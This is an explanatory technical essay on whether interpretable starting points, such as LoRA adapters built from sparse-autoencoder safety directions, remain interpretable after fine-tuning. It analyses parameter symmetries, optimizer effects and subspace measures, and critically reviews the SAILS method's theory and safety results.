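# Does interpretable initialization leave any interpretability in the trained model?

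## What it means to start from something interpretable

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting a set of numbers, the model's parameters, in small steps until the model does its task well. The starting numbers are usually random, or left over from earlier training that nobody designed to be readable. Interpretable initialization means choosing at least some of them because they represent something meaningful to a person, such as a concept, a word or a rule. People who train models this way often call the finished model interpretable, meaning that a person can understand how it arrives at its outputs.

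A language model might comply too readily with harmful requests. To fix this, engineers could attach a small trainable part, called an adapter, and initialize it from two vectors found inside the model, labeled "ethics" and "refusal". They would then train the adapter for a few thousand steps, each of which changes its numbers a little. If the model then refused what it should, they might call the adapter interpretable on the grounds that it consists of ethics and refusal. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method of this general kind, called SAILS. With its batch size and training set, one pass through the data takes about 3,600 steps.

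The adapter did consist of ethics and refusal when training began, but the training objective scored only the model's answers. We call this free training, which means optimizing for the task alone, with nothing in the loss (the number that training minimizes) or the update rule to preserve the starting meaning. It's an open question whether the labels "ethics" and "refusal" still apply afterward.

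Interpretable starting points fall into three families: meaningful directions, which include words and rules; sparse bases, which are large learned dictionaries of directions; and concept bottlenecks, which are layers whose units stand for named concepts. The families overlap considerably. For example, the engineers above might well have taken their two directions from a sparse basis.

### Directions, words and rules

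A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each word or piece of a word. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. Single entries are usually hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Concepts seem to correspond more often to directions, which are fixed combinations of entries, than to single entries.

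As a toy example, suppose activations have two entries and the "ethics" direction is (0.6, 0.8). We measure how much ethics an activation contains by multiplying it with the direction entry by entry and adding the results. The activation (5, 10) gives 3 + 8 = 11, which is a lot. The activation (8, −6) gives 4.8 − 4.8 = 0, so it contains none, although its entries are large. If the "ethics" label is right, adding a positive multiple of the direction to an activation makes the model behave as if the text had more to do with ethics.

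Adding a direction in this way is an intervention, which means setting a component to a chosen value and observing how the output changes. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a well-known example in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A component associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that component with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The components belonged to a substitute network that imitates the model, but the changed answer came from the model itself. The swap would probably have failed if "Texas" had been the wrong label, so it is a much stronger test of the label than only watching the component become active.

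Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task, such as turning English questions into database queries. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, which is expensive for a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method that many later adapters copy. The original weight matrix W₀ stays frozen, and training changes only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product supplies a correction. For an input x the layer computes

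W₀x + BAx.

If W₀ is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million entries. With a rank of 16, B is 1,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 1,000, so training adjusts only 32,000 numbers.

*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a fairly natural way to interpret these matrices in a variant of LoRA. Each row of A is a condition, a direction that the adapter measures in its input. Each column of B is a steering direction, which the adapter adds to the layer's output in proportion to that measurement. Suppose the rank is 1, the row of A picks out requests about weapons, and the column of B is the refusal direction. The adapter then adds the refusal direction when a request concerns weapons. At higher ranks, the variant applies only the few best-matching row-column pairs to each input. Plain LoRA applies every pair, subtracting the steering direction where the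 match is negative, and sixteen such contributions at once are much harder to interpret than one.

A standard LoRA adapter starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Their product is zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. Interpretable initialization instead starts with weights that a person can read, such as named directions in the columns of B. Free training then lets the task loss change both matrices without constraint.

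As with directions, a component initialized from words, rules or frequency bands is interpretable before training. A soft prompt is a string of trainable vectors put before the input instead of words. It can start as the vectors for "Is this review positive?", and training can then move them to values that match no word. A rule such as "if the pulse is high and the blood pressure is low, sound the alarm" can supply the starting structure of a small model, and training then shifts the boundaries of "high" and "low". An audio model can start with filters that each pass a known band of frequencies, and training moves the edges of the bands.

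### Sparse bases and their labels

Researchers usually find the named directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the early papers to apply SAEs to language models. The method is based on the idea that a model represents many more concepts than its activations have entries, and that it can do so because only a few concepts matter for any one piece of text.

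An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature values, z = f(W_enc x + b_enc), where f sets most of the values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec,

in which each dⱼ is the decoder direction of feature j, the vector that the feature contributes when it is active. Their dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 features, 32 for every entry of the activation. For a sentence about a surgeon who won't operate without a signature, the encoder might give 4.0 to a feature for medicine, 2.5 to one for consent, small values to a few dozen others and zero to the rest. The decoder adds up those few directions in those amounts.

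The standard training loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction, the second penalizes large and numerous feature values, and λ sets their relative weight. Neither term measures whether a person can make sense of a feature, so, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the loss would be just as low if the directions were unreadable. People look for readability afterwards. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, calls a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

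Tens of thousands of features are too many to check by hand. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 and also scored the explanations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues extended the approach to SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. Then, for each feature, they gave an explainer model 40 short passages with the words where the feature was active marked. One feature was active on phrases like "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal.

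A scorer model then tests the description, and it can do so in several ways:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts from the description how active the feature will be at each word, and the score is the correlation with the true values.
- In detection, it judges whether a whole passage activates the feature.
- In fuzzing, it judges whether somebody has marked the right words in a passage. A description that gets the words right and the contexts wrong does well here and worse on detection.
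- In intervention scoring, the model writes text with and without a push on the feature, and the score is how much more predictable the description becomes from the pushed text.

Intervention scoring, unlike the other methods, evaluates a feature by its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the inputs on which it is active. An adapter that copies a decoder direction into a column of B uses that direction to write, whereas most automatic labels describe the inputs on which the feature was active. The label may still apply, but that is an assumption even before training. The label also describes the feature in one model on one sample of text, and fine-tuning changes the model.

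### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model, or CBM, has named concepts built into its architecture. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) uses knee x-rays as one example. One part of the model, g, takes an x-ray x and predicts ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another part, f, predicts the severity of arthritis from those ten values alone, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can intervene by correcting that value, and f then recomputes the severity estimate.

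The concept labels normally come from people who annotated the training images, but some newer versions take them from other AI models. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one in which a language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, supplies the scores, so the labels are only as reliable as CLIP.

Koh and colleagues trained their models in three ways. Independent training fits g to the annotated concepts and f to the true concept values, separately. Sequential training fits g to the concepts and then fits f to whatever g predicts. Joint training fits both at once, on the sum

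task loss + λ × concept loss.

The concept loss penalizes any difference between the predicted concepts and the annotations. It applies until the last training step, though its weight can be small. For the joint models they reported, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the x-rays and λ = 0.01 for bird identification. Independent and sequential training never use the task loss to update g.

CBMs therefore test a stronger condition than initialization alone. In a jointly trained CBM, the concept loss pushes the units back towards their named concepts at every step, whereas nothing preserves the adapter's initial meaning during training. If the CBM's units still carry information beyond their concepts, a problem known as leakage, that is evidence against free training too, since free training offers less protection. Good results from CBMs are harder to transfer because they may be due to the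 concept loss. A closer analogue of the adapter would be a model in which g is trained first on the concepts and then on the task loss alone.

### Three claims about one adapter

When the engineers call their adapter interpretable, they could mean any of the following:

1. The start was interpretable.
2. Training stayed near the start.
3. The final model is interpretable.

Before training begins, anyone with access to the base model can check whether the starting point is interpretable by scoring the labels or intervening on the directions. How near the final model is to that starting point can be measured by comparing the parameters before and after training, for example by the angle between the old refusal direction and the new one. Finding out whether the final model is interpretable requires tests on the final model itself. Most users care about the final model's interpretability because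 that is the model they will use.

If the initial labels were right and the vectors hardly moved, it is reasonable to guess that the labels are still right, but an unchanged vector does not guarantee that the adapter behaves as it did before. Consider again the rank-1 adapter that adds refusal to requests about weapons. Suppose training leaves the column of B unchanged but turns the row of A so that it picks out anything to do with chemistry. The steering direction is still correctly labeled "refusal", and the angle between its old and new positions is 0°, but the adapter now refuses requests for help with chemistry homework. Someone who inspected only B would not detect the change.

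The distance the weights move from their initialization doesn't determine whether the trained model is interpretable either. Suppose the column of B rotates by 90° during training and ends up aligned with a direction for legal advice. None of its starting meaning is left, but a person who labels the adapter again may have no trouble reading it. If so, the final model is interpretable, but little of that is due to its initialization.

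*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers should say exactly which quantity they claim to know, which interventions bear on it, and which rival explanations fit the evidence equally well. It gives "Is this the honesty feature?" as an example of a question without a precise target. "Is this adapter interpretable?" has the same problem unless someone specifies which of the three claims it is about.

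### What to ask of the finished model

A reader may want an interpretable final model to have labels that are still right, labelled parts that cause its behaviour, and labelled parts that account for most of that behaviour. A model can have any one of these properties without the others.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses separate tests for whether a neuron's label is correct and whether the neuron plays a causal role. The observational test checks whether the neuron is active on all texts that refer to the concept in its label, and on no others. The intervention test checks whether the concept influences the model's behaviour through that neuron.

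A label can correctly describe a part that has no effect on the network's final output. Koh and colleagues describe networks that predict concepts through one output and the diagnosis through another, with no path from the concepts to the diagnosis. The bone-spur output might be correct for every patient, but overriding it would not change the diagnosis. It is also easy to mislabel a part that does affect the output. Removing a "refusal" component might stop refusals even if the component actually makes every answer short and apologetic. The mistake would show up on requests that have nothing to do with harm.

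*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) makes a similar distinction for CBMs between concept fidelity, which is how accurately the model predicts its concepts, and intervenability, which is whether its task predictions improve as a person supplies more of the true concept values. It also discusses completeness, which holds when the input contains no further information about the answer once the concepts are known. Completeness is a property of the chosen concepts, so if they leave out something the task needs, any model must either lose accuracy or get the missing information another way.

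Coverage needs a separate test because information can also reach the output by another route. Some CBMs have a side channel that carries unlabelled information around the bottleneck. An adapter needs no special design for this, because a rank-16 adapter with two named directions has fourteen unnamed ones. Both labels could be right and both named directions could affect the output, while the other fourteen produce most of the adapter's effect.

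How much coverage matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to make a model refuse more often needs only one correctly labelled cause of refusal. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* mentions a more ambitious goal, a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. Two correct labels do little to support that guarantee if an unlabelled component can produce deception.

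## What theory says optimization preserves

Free training scores only the model's answers, so two adapters that produce the same answers have the same loss, even if a person can read only one of them.

The labels "ethics" and "refusal" don't enter the updates either. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product BA, a matrix that shows how the loss responds to a small change in each entry of BA. By the chain rule, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Each column of B therefore moves in the direction that most reduces the loss on the inputs that match its row of A. A column that starts as "refusal" keeps that meaning only if doing so reduces the training loss, or if something about the training process keeps the column near its starting value.

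### Different columns, same adapter

LoRA also has a symmetry that makes individual columns hard to pin down. Take any invertible r by r matrix R, where r is the adapter's rank. Since R times R⁻¹ is the identity,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A).

Replacing B with BR and A with R⁻¹A mixes the columns of B and the rows of A, but R and R⁻¹ cancel in the product. The adapter therefore gives the same output as before on every input, so nobody can work out from its behaviour which columns B has.

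Suppose "ethics" is the direction (1, 0) and "refusal" is (0, 1). An input matches the ethics row with strength 3 and the refusal row with strength 1, so the adapter adds 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1). Rotating the columns by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the rows are adjusted to compensate, the same input matches the new rows with strengths 2.83 and −1.41. The adapter then adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) − 1.41 × (−0.71, 0.71), which is still (3, 1), up to rounding.

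The two columns still span the same plane, but both labels are wrong. The "ethics" column is now an equal blend of ethics and refusal, and the "refusal" column is refusal minus ethics. An engineer who deletes the "refusal" component would expect (3, 0) but get (2, 2), which has twice as much refusal as before the deletion.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that, depending on R, deleting one component can change BA by any amount at or above BA's smallest singular value (roughly, the strength of its weakest independent part). When Kim rewrote six trained LoRA adapters in equivalent forms, their predictions stayed the same, but gradient-based scores could mark different components as expendable.

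R does not change the plane itself. *LoRA-Muon* (2026), which proposes an optimizer for LoRA, proves that the projection onto the space spanned by each factor is the same for every invertible R. An engineer who has kept the original two directions can therefore undo the rotation by rewriting the new columns in terms of the old ones. Without that step, there is little reason to trust a label attached to "column 2".

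Some designs give individual columns a definite role. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) argues that statements about single LoRA components are meaningful only if training breaks the symmetry, and it uses a form of training that does. The resulting order of importance matched the structure of the learned update much better than random orders did, but a stable order does not by itself give the components a human-readable meaning. The TopKLoRA variant also breaks the symmetry, because mixing the rows would change which row-column pairs it applies to an input.

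### What gradient flow holds constant

Equivalent adapters can exist without training moving the weights from one to another. Theorists usually study this with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gradient is always perpendicular to the changes that a symmetry allows, because those changes leave the loss the same. Gradient flow therefore never moves the weights directly along the LoRA symmetry.

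A conserved quantity comes with this. Under gradient flow, B changes at the rate −GAᵀ and A at the rate −BᵀG. Working out the products, BᵀB and AAᵀ both change at the rate −(BᵀGAᵀ + AGᵀB). Their difference,

C = BᵀB − AAᵀ,

therefore stays at its starting value for as long as training lasts, whatever the data.

For two columns b₁ and b₂ with rows a₁ and a₂, C contains three separate numbers. Two are the differences between the squared length of a column and that of its row, and the third is the difference between b₁·b₂ and a₁·a₂. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) gives the equivalent three for a small linear network. In *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023) prove that two-layer linear networks, which have the same form as BA, have r(r+1)/2 such numbers at full rank and no further independent ones. At rank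 16 there are 136 conserved numbers, and a 16 by 16 matrix R has 256 free entries, which leaves 120 degrees of freedom for mixing the components.

The simplest case for seeing how much this protects a label is when A starts at zero and the columns of B start perpendicular with length 1. Then BᵀB equals the identity plus AAᵀ throughout training, so while A is small, the columns roughly keep their lengths and stay nearly perpendicular. But the conserved numbers don't determine which way the columns point, so the columns can all rotate together. If the rows of A in the 45° example are perpendicular and equally long, the rotated adapter has the same C as the original. Motion that never goes directly along the symmetry can still add up to a net rotation.

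Rotating the starting columns within their plane also makes no difference to the function gradient descent learns. If one adapter starts with the columns "ethics" and "refusal" and another with their 45° mixtures, both with A at zero, the two compute the same function after every step because gradient descent treats rotated copies alike. An interpretable initialization may well help the task through its choice of plane, but not through its choice of axes within that plane.

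### Adam, momentum and weight decay

Real training takes finite steps on small batches of data, so C stays only approximately constant. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) extend the analysis to the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models, and study how well the conservation laws hold under such steps. In *Keep the Momentum*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024) find that momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, generally reduces the number of conserved quantities in a two-layer linear network from r(r+1)/2 to r(r−1)/2, and that the remaining quantities depend on time and on how fast the weights are moving.

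Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If it shrinks both factors at the rate λ, C decays as e^(−2λt). Given long enough, BᵀB and AAᵀ become equal and C retains no trace of the initialization. Short fine-tuning runs end well before then. With the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ that Wang and colleagues used and a common weight decay of 0.01, 3,600 steps of decay would shrink C by about 0.4%. Weight decay also doesn't favour the labelled axes, because rotating the weights doesn't change their total squared size.

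Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, makes a much bigger difference. It divides each entry's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so all entries move at similar speeds. Suppose a weight b = 1 multiplies a weight a = 0.1. Under gradient descent, each weight moves in proportion to the other, so b moves only a tenth as fast as a. This gives a large labelled B some protection when it is paired with a small A. Adam removes that protection by moving both at about the same speed. If a and b each grow by 0.1, b² − a² rises from 0.99 to 1.17.

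*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) compares how optimizers treat rotated copies of a model. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, and the newer optimizer Muon treat them alike. Adam doesn't, because it squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring before rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Singh trained transformers that began as the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their attention weights were 56% apart. Rotated LoRA adapters also diverge at the first step under Adam.

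Adam's sensitivity to the axes is not evidence that their meaning lasts through training. Under Adam, it matters whether the columns start as "ethics" and "refusal" or as mixtures of the two, which could in principle help preserve the labels. But Adam gives special status to whatever occupies a column, and it would treat the mixtures the same way if training had started from them.

### Lazy training and feature learning

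Symmetry does not determine how far the weights move during training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) describes lazy training, in which the loss falls a long way while the weights barely move. The model then behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. In the opposite regime, usually called feature learning, the weights move far enough to change what the model's components respond to.

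Scale is the main reason for the difference. Suppose we multiply a model's output by α. With α = 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to produce the same change in output. Chizat and colleagues prove that if the output starts at zero, the distance the weights travel in a fixed training time shrinks in proportion to 1/α. For a squared-error loss, they give a condition that is enough for lazy training:

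‖h(w₀) − y*‖ × ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖² ≪ 1.

Here h(w₀) is the output at the start, y* is the target, Dh is the sensitivity of the output to the weights, and D²h measures how quickly that sensitivity changes as the weights move. Training is lazy when the output starts close to the target, or when its sensitivity to the weights is high and changes little as they move. Large initial weights favour lazy training, provided the starting output stays bounded. Very wide layers also favour it under the usual scaling, which divides the summed output of m units by √m. Using small initial weights or dividing by m instead favours feature learning.

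Under gradient flow, the difference between the squared lengths of a rank-1 adapter's column B and row A stays constant. Suppose the labelled column starts with length 1, the row starts at zero, and the task needs a correction BA of size 0.1. The column then ends with length 1.005 and the row with length 0.1, so nearly all the growth is in the row. If the column starts with length 0.1 instead, it ends with length 0.32. Training has then added at least two thirds of the final column, and that part may or may not point towards refusal.

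Wang and colleagues start their columns at length 0.1, so in Gemma-2-2B, where each column has 2,304 entries, a typical entry starts with a magnitude of about 0.002. At their learning rate, Adam could move an entry that far in about 40 steps if its gradient kept the same sign, and one pass through their data takes 3,600 steps. Gradients often change sign, so this estimates only how fast the columns could move. Still, it suggests that nobody should assume lazy training here without measuring it.

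Lazy training can also lower accuracy. Chizat and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in both regimes. A wide VGG-11 network reached 89.7% accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime, and a ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. These networks started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning makes a smaller change to a model that already works, so an adapter may well lose much less accuracy.

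Even when training is lazy, the labels on the starting components don't explain what the model has learned. The components are still recognizable, but the new behaviour comes from many small, unlabeled shifts in the weights. Weights can also stay near a random initialization that had no meaning to preserve. Korznikov and colleagues suspect lazy training in SAEs whose decoder directions remain close to their random initial values.

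### The unequal roles of B and A

In LoRA, training changes the two factors, A and B, by different amounts. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa several times and compared the resulting matrices. Only the B matrices came out similar when they trained on one task from different random starts, and only the A matrices did when they trained on different tasks from the same start. Roughly speaking, B depended on the task and A on the initialization. *IPA* (2025) repeated the comparison across 27 reasoning tasks and reached a similar view, that A mainly compresses the input while B adapts to the task.

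Zhu and colleagues explain this with a linear model. If A stays at random values, the adapter receives a reduced version of its input, but B can still send the result in any direction. If B stays at random values, the adapter can write only within the r directions that B spans, whatever A learns. They prove that when r is small compared with the number of dimensions, training only B does at least as well as training only A, with high probability. In practice the gap varied a lot. In one test on images in unfamiliar styles, training only B gave 72.6% accuracy and training only A gave 66.3%, but on a news summarization task the main scores were 42.9 and 42.4, respectively.

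Wang and colleagues cite this asymmetry as a reason to put the meaningful directions in B. But the task shapes B most, so those directions may be more likely to change there. If the best correction lies partly outside the labelled subspace, training will move the columns of B out of it.

Part of the asymmetry may come from LoRA's usual initialization, though, because B starts at zero and has no initial directions to keep. Yen, Si and colleagues (2024) observe in *LoRA Done RITE* that one factor often changes a great deal while the other stays nearly fixed. They attribute this to the factors' different starting scales combined with scale-sensitive optimizers. Zhu and colleagues also tried the reverse start, with B random and A at zero, and got almost the same average score (87.8 against 87.7). The reverse start therefore works for the task, but these scores don't measure how much of a nonzero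 B survives training, which is what matters for an adapter built from named directions.

### Measuring how far a subspace has turned

R can mix the columns of B without changing the adapter, so a fair comparison of B before and after training has to include the subspace those columns span. Principal angles measure how far apart the old and new subspaces are. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in the old subspace and a unit vector in the new one. Each of the remaining r − 1 angles is defined the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. If U and V have orthonormal columns that span the old and new subspaces respectively, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of UᵀV.

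Two common summaries combine the angles into one number:

- The Grassmann distance is √(θ₁² + … + θᵣ²), which is 0 when the subspaces coincide.
- The overlap is the average of cos²θᵢ, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Wang and colleagues use a related measure, the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two projection matrices, which equals √(2r(1 − overlap)). Their theorems on recovering a safety subspace use this distance, but they concern the subspace that the SAE supplies before training.

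An overlap means little without a baseline. A random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures, on average, r/d of a unit vector's squared length, so the expected overlap between two random r-dimensional subspaces is also r/d. For a rank-16 adapter in Gemma-2-2B, this is 16/2,304, or about 0.7%. An overlap of 30% after training would mean that most of the starting subspace had been lost, but it would still be over forty times the chance level. The baseline assumes that all directions are equally likely, but activations in real models tend to concentrate in some directions, so two unrelated adapters might overlap by more than r/d.

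A single average can also hide how the directions changed. An overlap of 50% could mean that every direction had turned by 45°, or that half of the directions were intact and the other half were lost. The full list of angles distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't show whether the directions within the subspace still match their labels. In the two-column example, both principal angles are 0° and the overlap is 1, although each column has turned by 45°. Comparing each column with its own starting direction would reveal the turn, with a cosine of 0.71, and the subspace comparison would then show that the turn is reversible.

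### A label has three parts

Suppose the engineers prevent all of this by freezing the columns of B and training only A. The refusal column is now exactly what it was. Whether "refusal" is still the right label depends on more than the column, as the general form that Zhu and colleagues use for an adapted layer makes clear:

output = ψ((W₀ + BA) φ(input)).

Here φ is the processing before the adapted weights and ψ is the processing after them. The label "refusal" is a claim about what activates the component (which depends on φ and a row of A), the direction it writes (a column of B), and what later layers do with that direction (which depends on ψ). Freezing B fixes only the direction the component writes.

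In the earlier example, the adapter began to refuse chemistry homework because the row of A had turned, which changed the requests that activated it. The effect on later layers can change too. Wang and colleagues put adapters in layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Suppose the layer-5 adapter still writes the refusal direction whenever a request is harmful, but the layer-10 adapter learns to detect that direction and replace it with one for legal disclaimers. The layer-5 column would match the SAE's refusal vector exactly and still be active on the right requests, but the model would answer a harmful request helpfully and add a disclaimer at the end.

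An adapter in a single layer avoids most of this, since the layers after it keep their original weights. But their response to the refusal direction can still depend on what else the adapter adds at the same time. The row of A can also change, and with B frozen, all of the learning happens there.

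## Adapters started from sparse-autoencoder directions

SAILS, the method behind the opening example, loads directions from an SAE into the columns of the adapter's matrix B, then trains both B and A. Wang and colleagues posted a first version of their paper in December 2025 and published the final version in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Both versions report how far B turned during training, so readers can compare the claim of interpretability with some data.

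### From SAE features to the columns of B

The procedure starts with two sets of text, one of safe responses and one of unsafe responses. Wang and colleagues run both sets through the model, pass the activations at each chosen layer through a pretrained SAE, and average every feature's value over each set. The score of feature i is the absolute difference between the two averages:

Δᵢ = |average on safe text − average on unsafe text|.

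They keep the top 30% of features by this score. A feature for apologies would probably score high, but so would any other feature that happens to be more common in one set, such as a feature for short replies.

As a check, they had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, read the automatic description of each selected feature and judge whether it concerned safety. About 35% did, compared with less than 5% of randomly chosen features. The selection is therefore much better than chance, but by this count about two thirds of the selected directions have no obvious connection with safety. (The 30% is probably not a share of the whole dictionary. Of 16,384 features, 30% is about 4,900, and 35% of those is about 1,700, which is more than twice the number of safety features that the random sample would suggest.)

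SAILS then stacks the decoder directions of the selected features as the rows of a matrix D and applies principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions that best summarize them. These are the leading eigenvectors of DᵀD. SAILS keeps enough of them to explain 80% of the variance, but never more than the adapter's rank, which is 16 in the main experiments.

PCA mixes the named features. If the selection contains only "ethics", with direction (1, 0), and "refusal", with direction (0.6, 0.8), the eigenvectors of DᵀD are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). These are the sum and difference of the two directions, rescaled to length 1. The sum explains 80% of the variance, so it meets the threshold by itself. The adapter would then start with one column that represents ethics and refusal equally, and no column that distinguishes them. In a real run, each column blends many features.

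SAILS then applies a QR decomposition, which turns a set of vectors into perpendicular vectors of length 1. PCA's eigenvectors already have that form, so QR changes at most their signs. QR is useful here because it also supplies the 2,288 directions of Gemma-2-2B's activation space outside the chosen subspace, which an optional constraint uses later. Finally, SAILS multiplies the 16 vectors by 0.1 and puts them into B.

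Wang and colleagues write that each column of B corresponds to a meaningful direction, and elsewhere that each is a linear combination of decoder directions. The second description is more accurate. Unlike the "ethics" and "refusal" columns of the opening example, individual columns in SAILS have no names even before the first training step. Mixing decoder directions needn't hurt performance, but it means the interpretability claim has to be about the subspace.

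In Wang and colleagues' overview diagram, A starts from random values, as in standard LoRA. Because B is no longer zero, BA isn't zero either, so the adapter alters the model before training begins. Each row of A at first responds to an arbitrary pattern in the input, and the adapter adds or subtracts its safety directions depending on that response. At the start, only the direction that each component writes has any meaning, and the adapter has to learn from scratch when to write it.

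It is also unclear how much of the trained adapter came from the SAE. The final version's appendix lists only the attention output matrix as a target. That makes sense because this matrix writes to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and the SAEs describe activations in that stream. But rank-16 adapters on this matrix in four layers of Gemma-2-2B have about 279,000 parameters, or 0.01% of the model, while the reported share is 0.24%. Adapters on all four attention matrices in all 26 layers would come to 0.24%, so the figure may come from the plain LoRA baseline. If it is correct for SAILS, the four output adapters hold only about 4% of the trained weights.

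### What the recovery theorems prove

Wang and colleagues justify the use of an SAE with theorems about finding the right subspace. They model an activation as

h = Ws + ξ,

where s lists the strengths of N concepts, each column of W is the direction of one concept, and ξ is noise. Of the N concepts, r are relevant to safety, and the target is the subspace that those r directions span. The error is the distance between the estimated and true projection matrices.

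Their method without an SAE subtracts the average unsafe activation from the average safe one. The result is a single vector inside the target subspace, and its error is exactly √(r − 1), or 3.87 for r = 16, however much data there is. For the SAE method they prove that the error is at most

2√r ν / (σ₀ − √r ν).

Here ν is an upper limit on how far each decoder direction lies from the true concept direction, and σ₀ is a lower limit on the smallest singular value of the matrix of true directions. That singular value is small when some concepts nearly duplicate others. With r = 16, σ₀ = 1 and ν = 0.05, the bound is 0.5, which means an overlap of at least 99% with the target. With ν = 0.1, the bound is 1.33 and the overlap is at least 94%. If ν reaches 0.25, the bound no longer holds.

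The proofs need four assumptions:

- The relevant concepts differ in average strength between safe and unsafe text by at least a fixed amount, and all other concepts have exactly the same average in both.
- Each concept has its own SAE feature, with little cross-talk between features and a bounded reconstruction error.
- The r relevant directions are linearly independent.
- The decoder directions lie within ν of the true ones.

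If the first two held and the threshold were well chosen, every selected feature would concern safety. The 35% figure suggests that some do not, although automatic descriptions can be wrong and may miss some relevant features.

The comparison between the two methods is also less informative than it looks. The error floor of √(r − 1) exists because the first method returns one direction when the target has r. Extracting 16 directions from the raw activations would avoid that floor, as does plain LoRA, which learns 16 directions. The SAE theorem concerns the span of all the selected features, but SAILS keeps only the leading principal components.

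Even with perfect recovery, the theorems would support only the claim that the start was interpretable.

### Safety results

Wang and colleagues trained three models on 11,532 conversations in which an assistant had stayed safe while a person tried to provoke it, plus 2,883 ordinary instructions to preserve general ability. A judge model, Kimi K2, scored the answers from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). The safety rate is the share of answers scored 1 or 2. The last column below is for the official chat versions of the models, which Google and Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure that takes far more resources.

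| Model | Original | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | SAILS | RLHF version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.8% | 87.6% | 89.2% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.6% | 92.4% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 99.2% | 97.8% |

SAILS also beat two methods that start LoRA from structured but unnamed directions. PiSSA starts from the main singular directions of the model's own weights, and the method the paper calls O-LoRA starts from perpendicular directions. On Gemma-2-2B, PiSSA reached 90.2% and O-LoRA reached 91.0%.

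A model can look safe by refusing everything, so the evaluation also included harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. The SAILS version of Gemma-2-2B refused 23.6% of these, against 50.0% for LoRA and 31.6% for the original model. It also refused 93.0% of the unsafe prompts, against 87.0% for LoRA. This is decent evidence that the training taught the model something more specific than caution.

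Some of the sample answers are odd, however. Asked how to smuggle drugs across a border, the SAILS model began, "Who is your favorite superhero?" and then said several times that it did not understand. Asked how to mix a bomb, it wrote about preventing damage to a device. Wang and colleagues list changing the subject and asking for clarification among the model's characteristic refusal patterns. It is reasonable to score both answers as safe, since neither helps anyone do harm. But the safety rate is the same whether the adapter writes "refusal" or something closer to "confusion", and that difference matters a great deal for interpretability.

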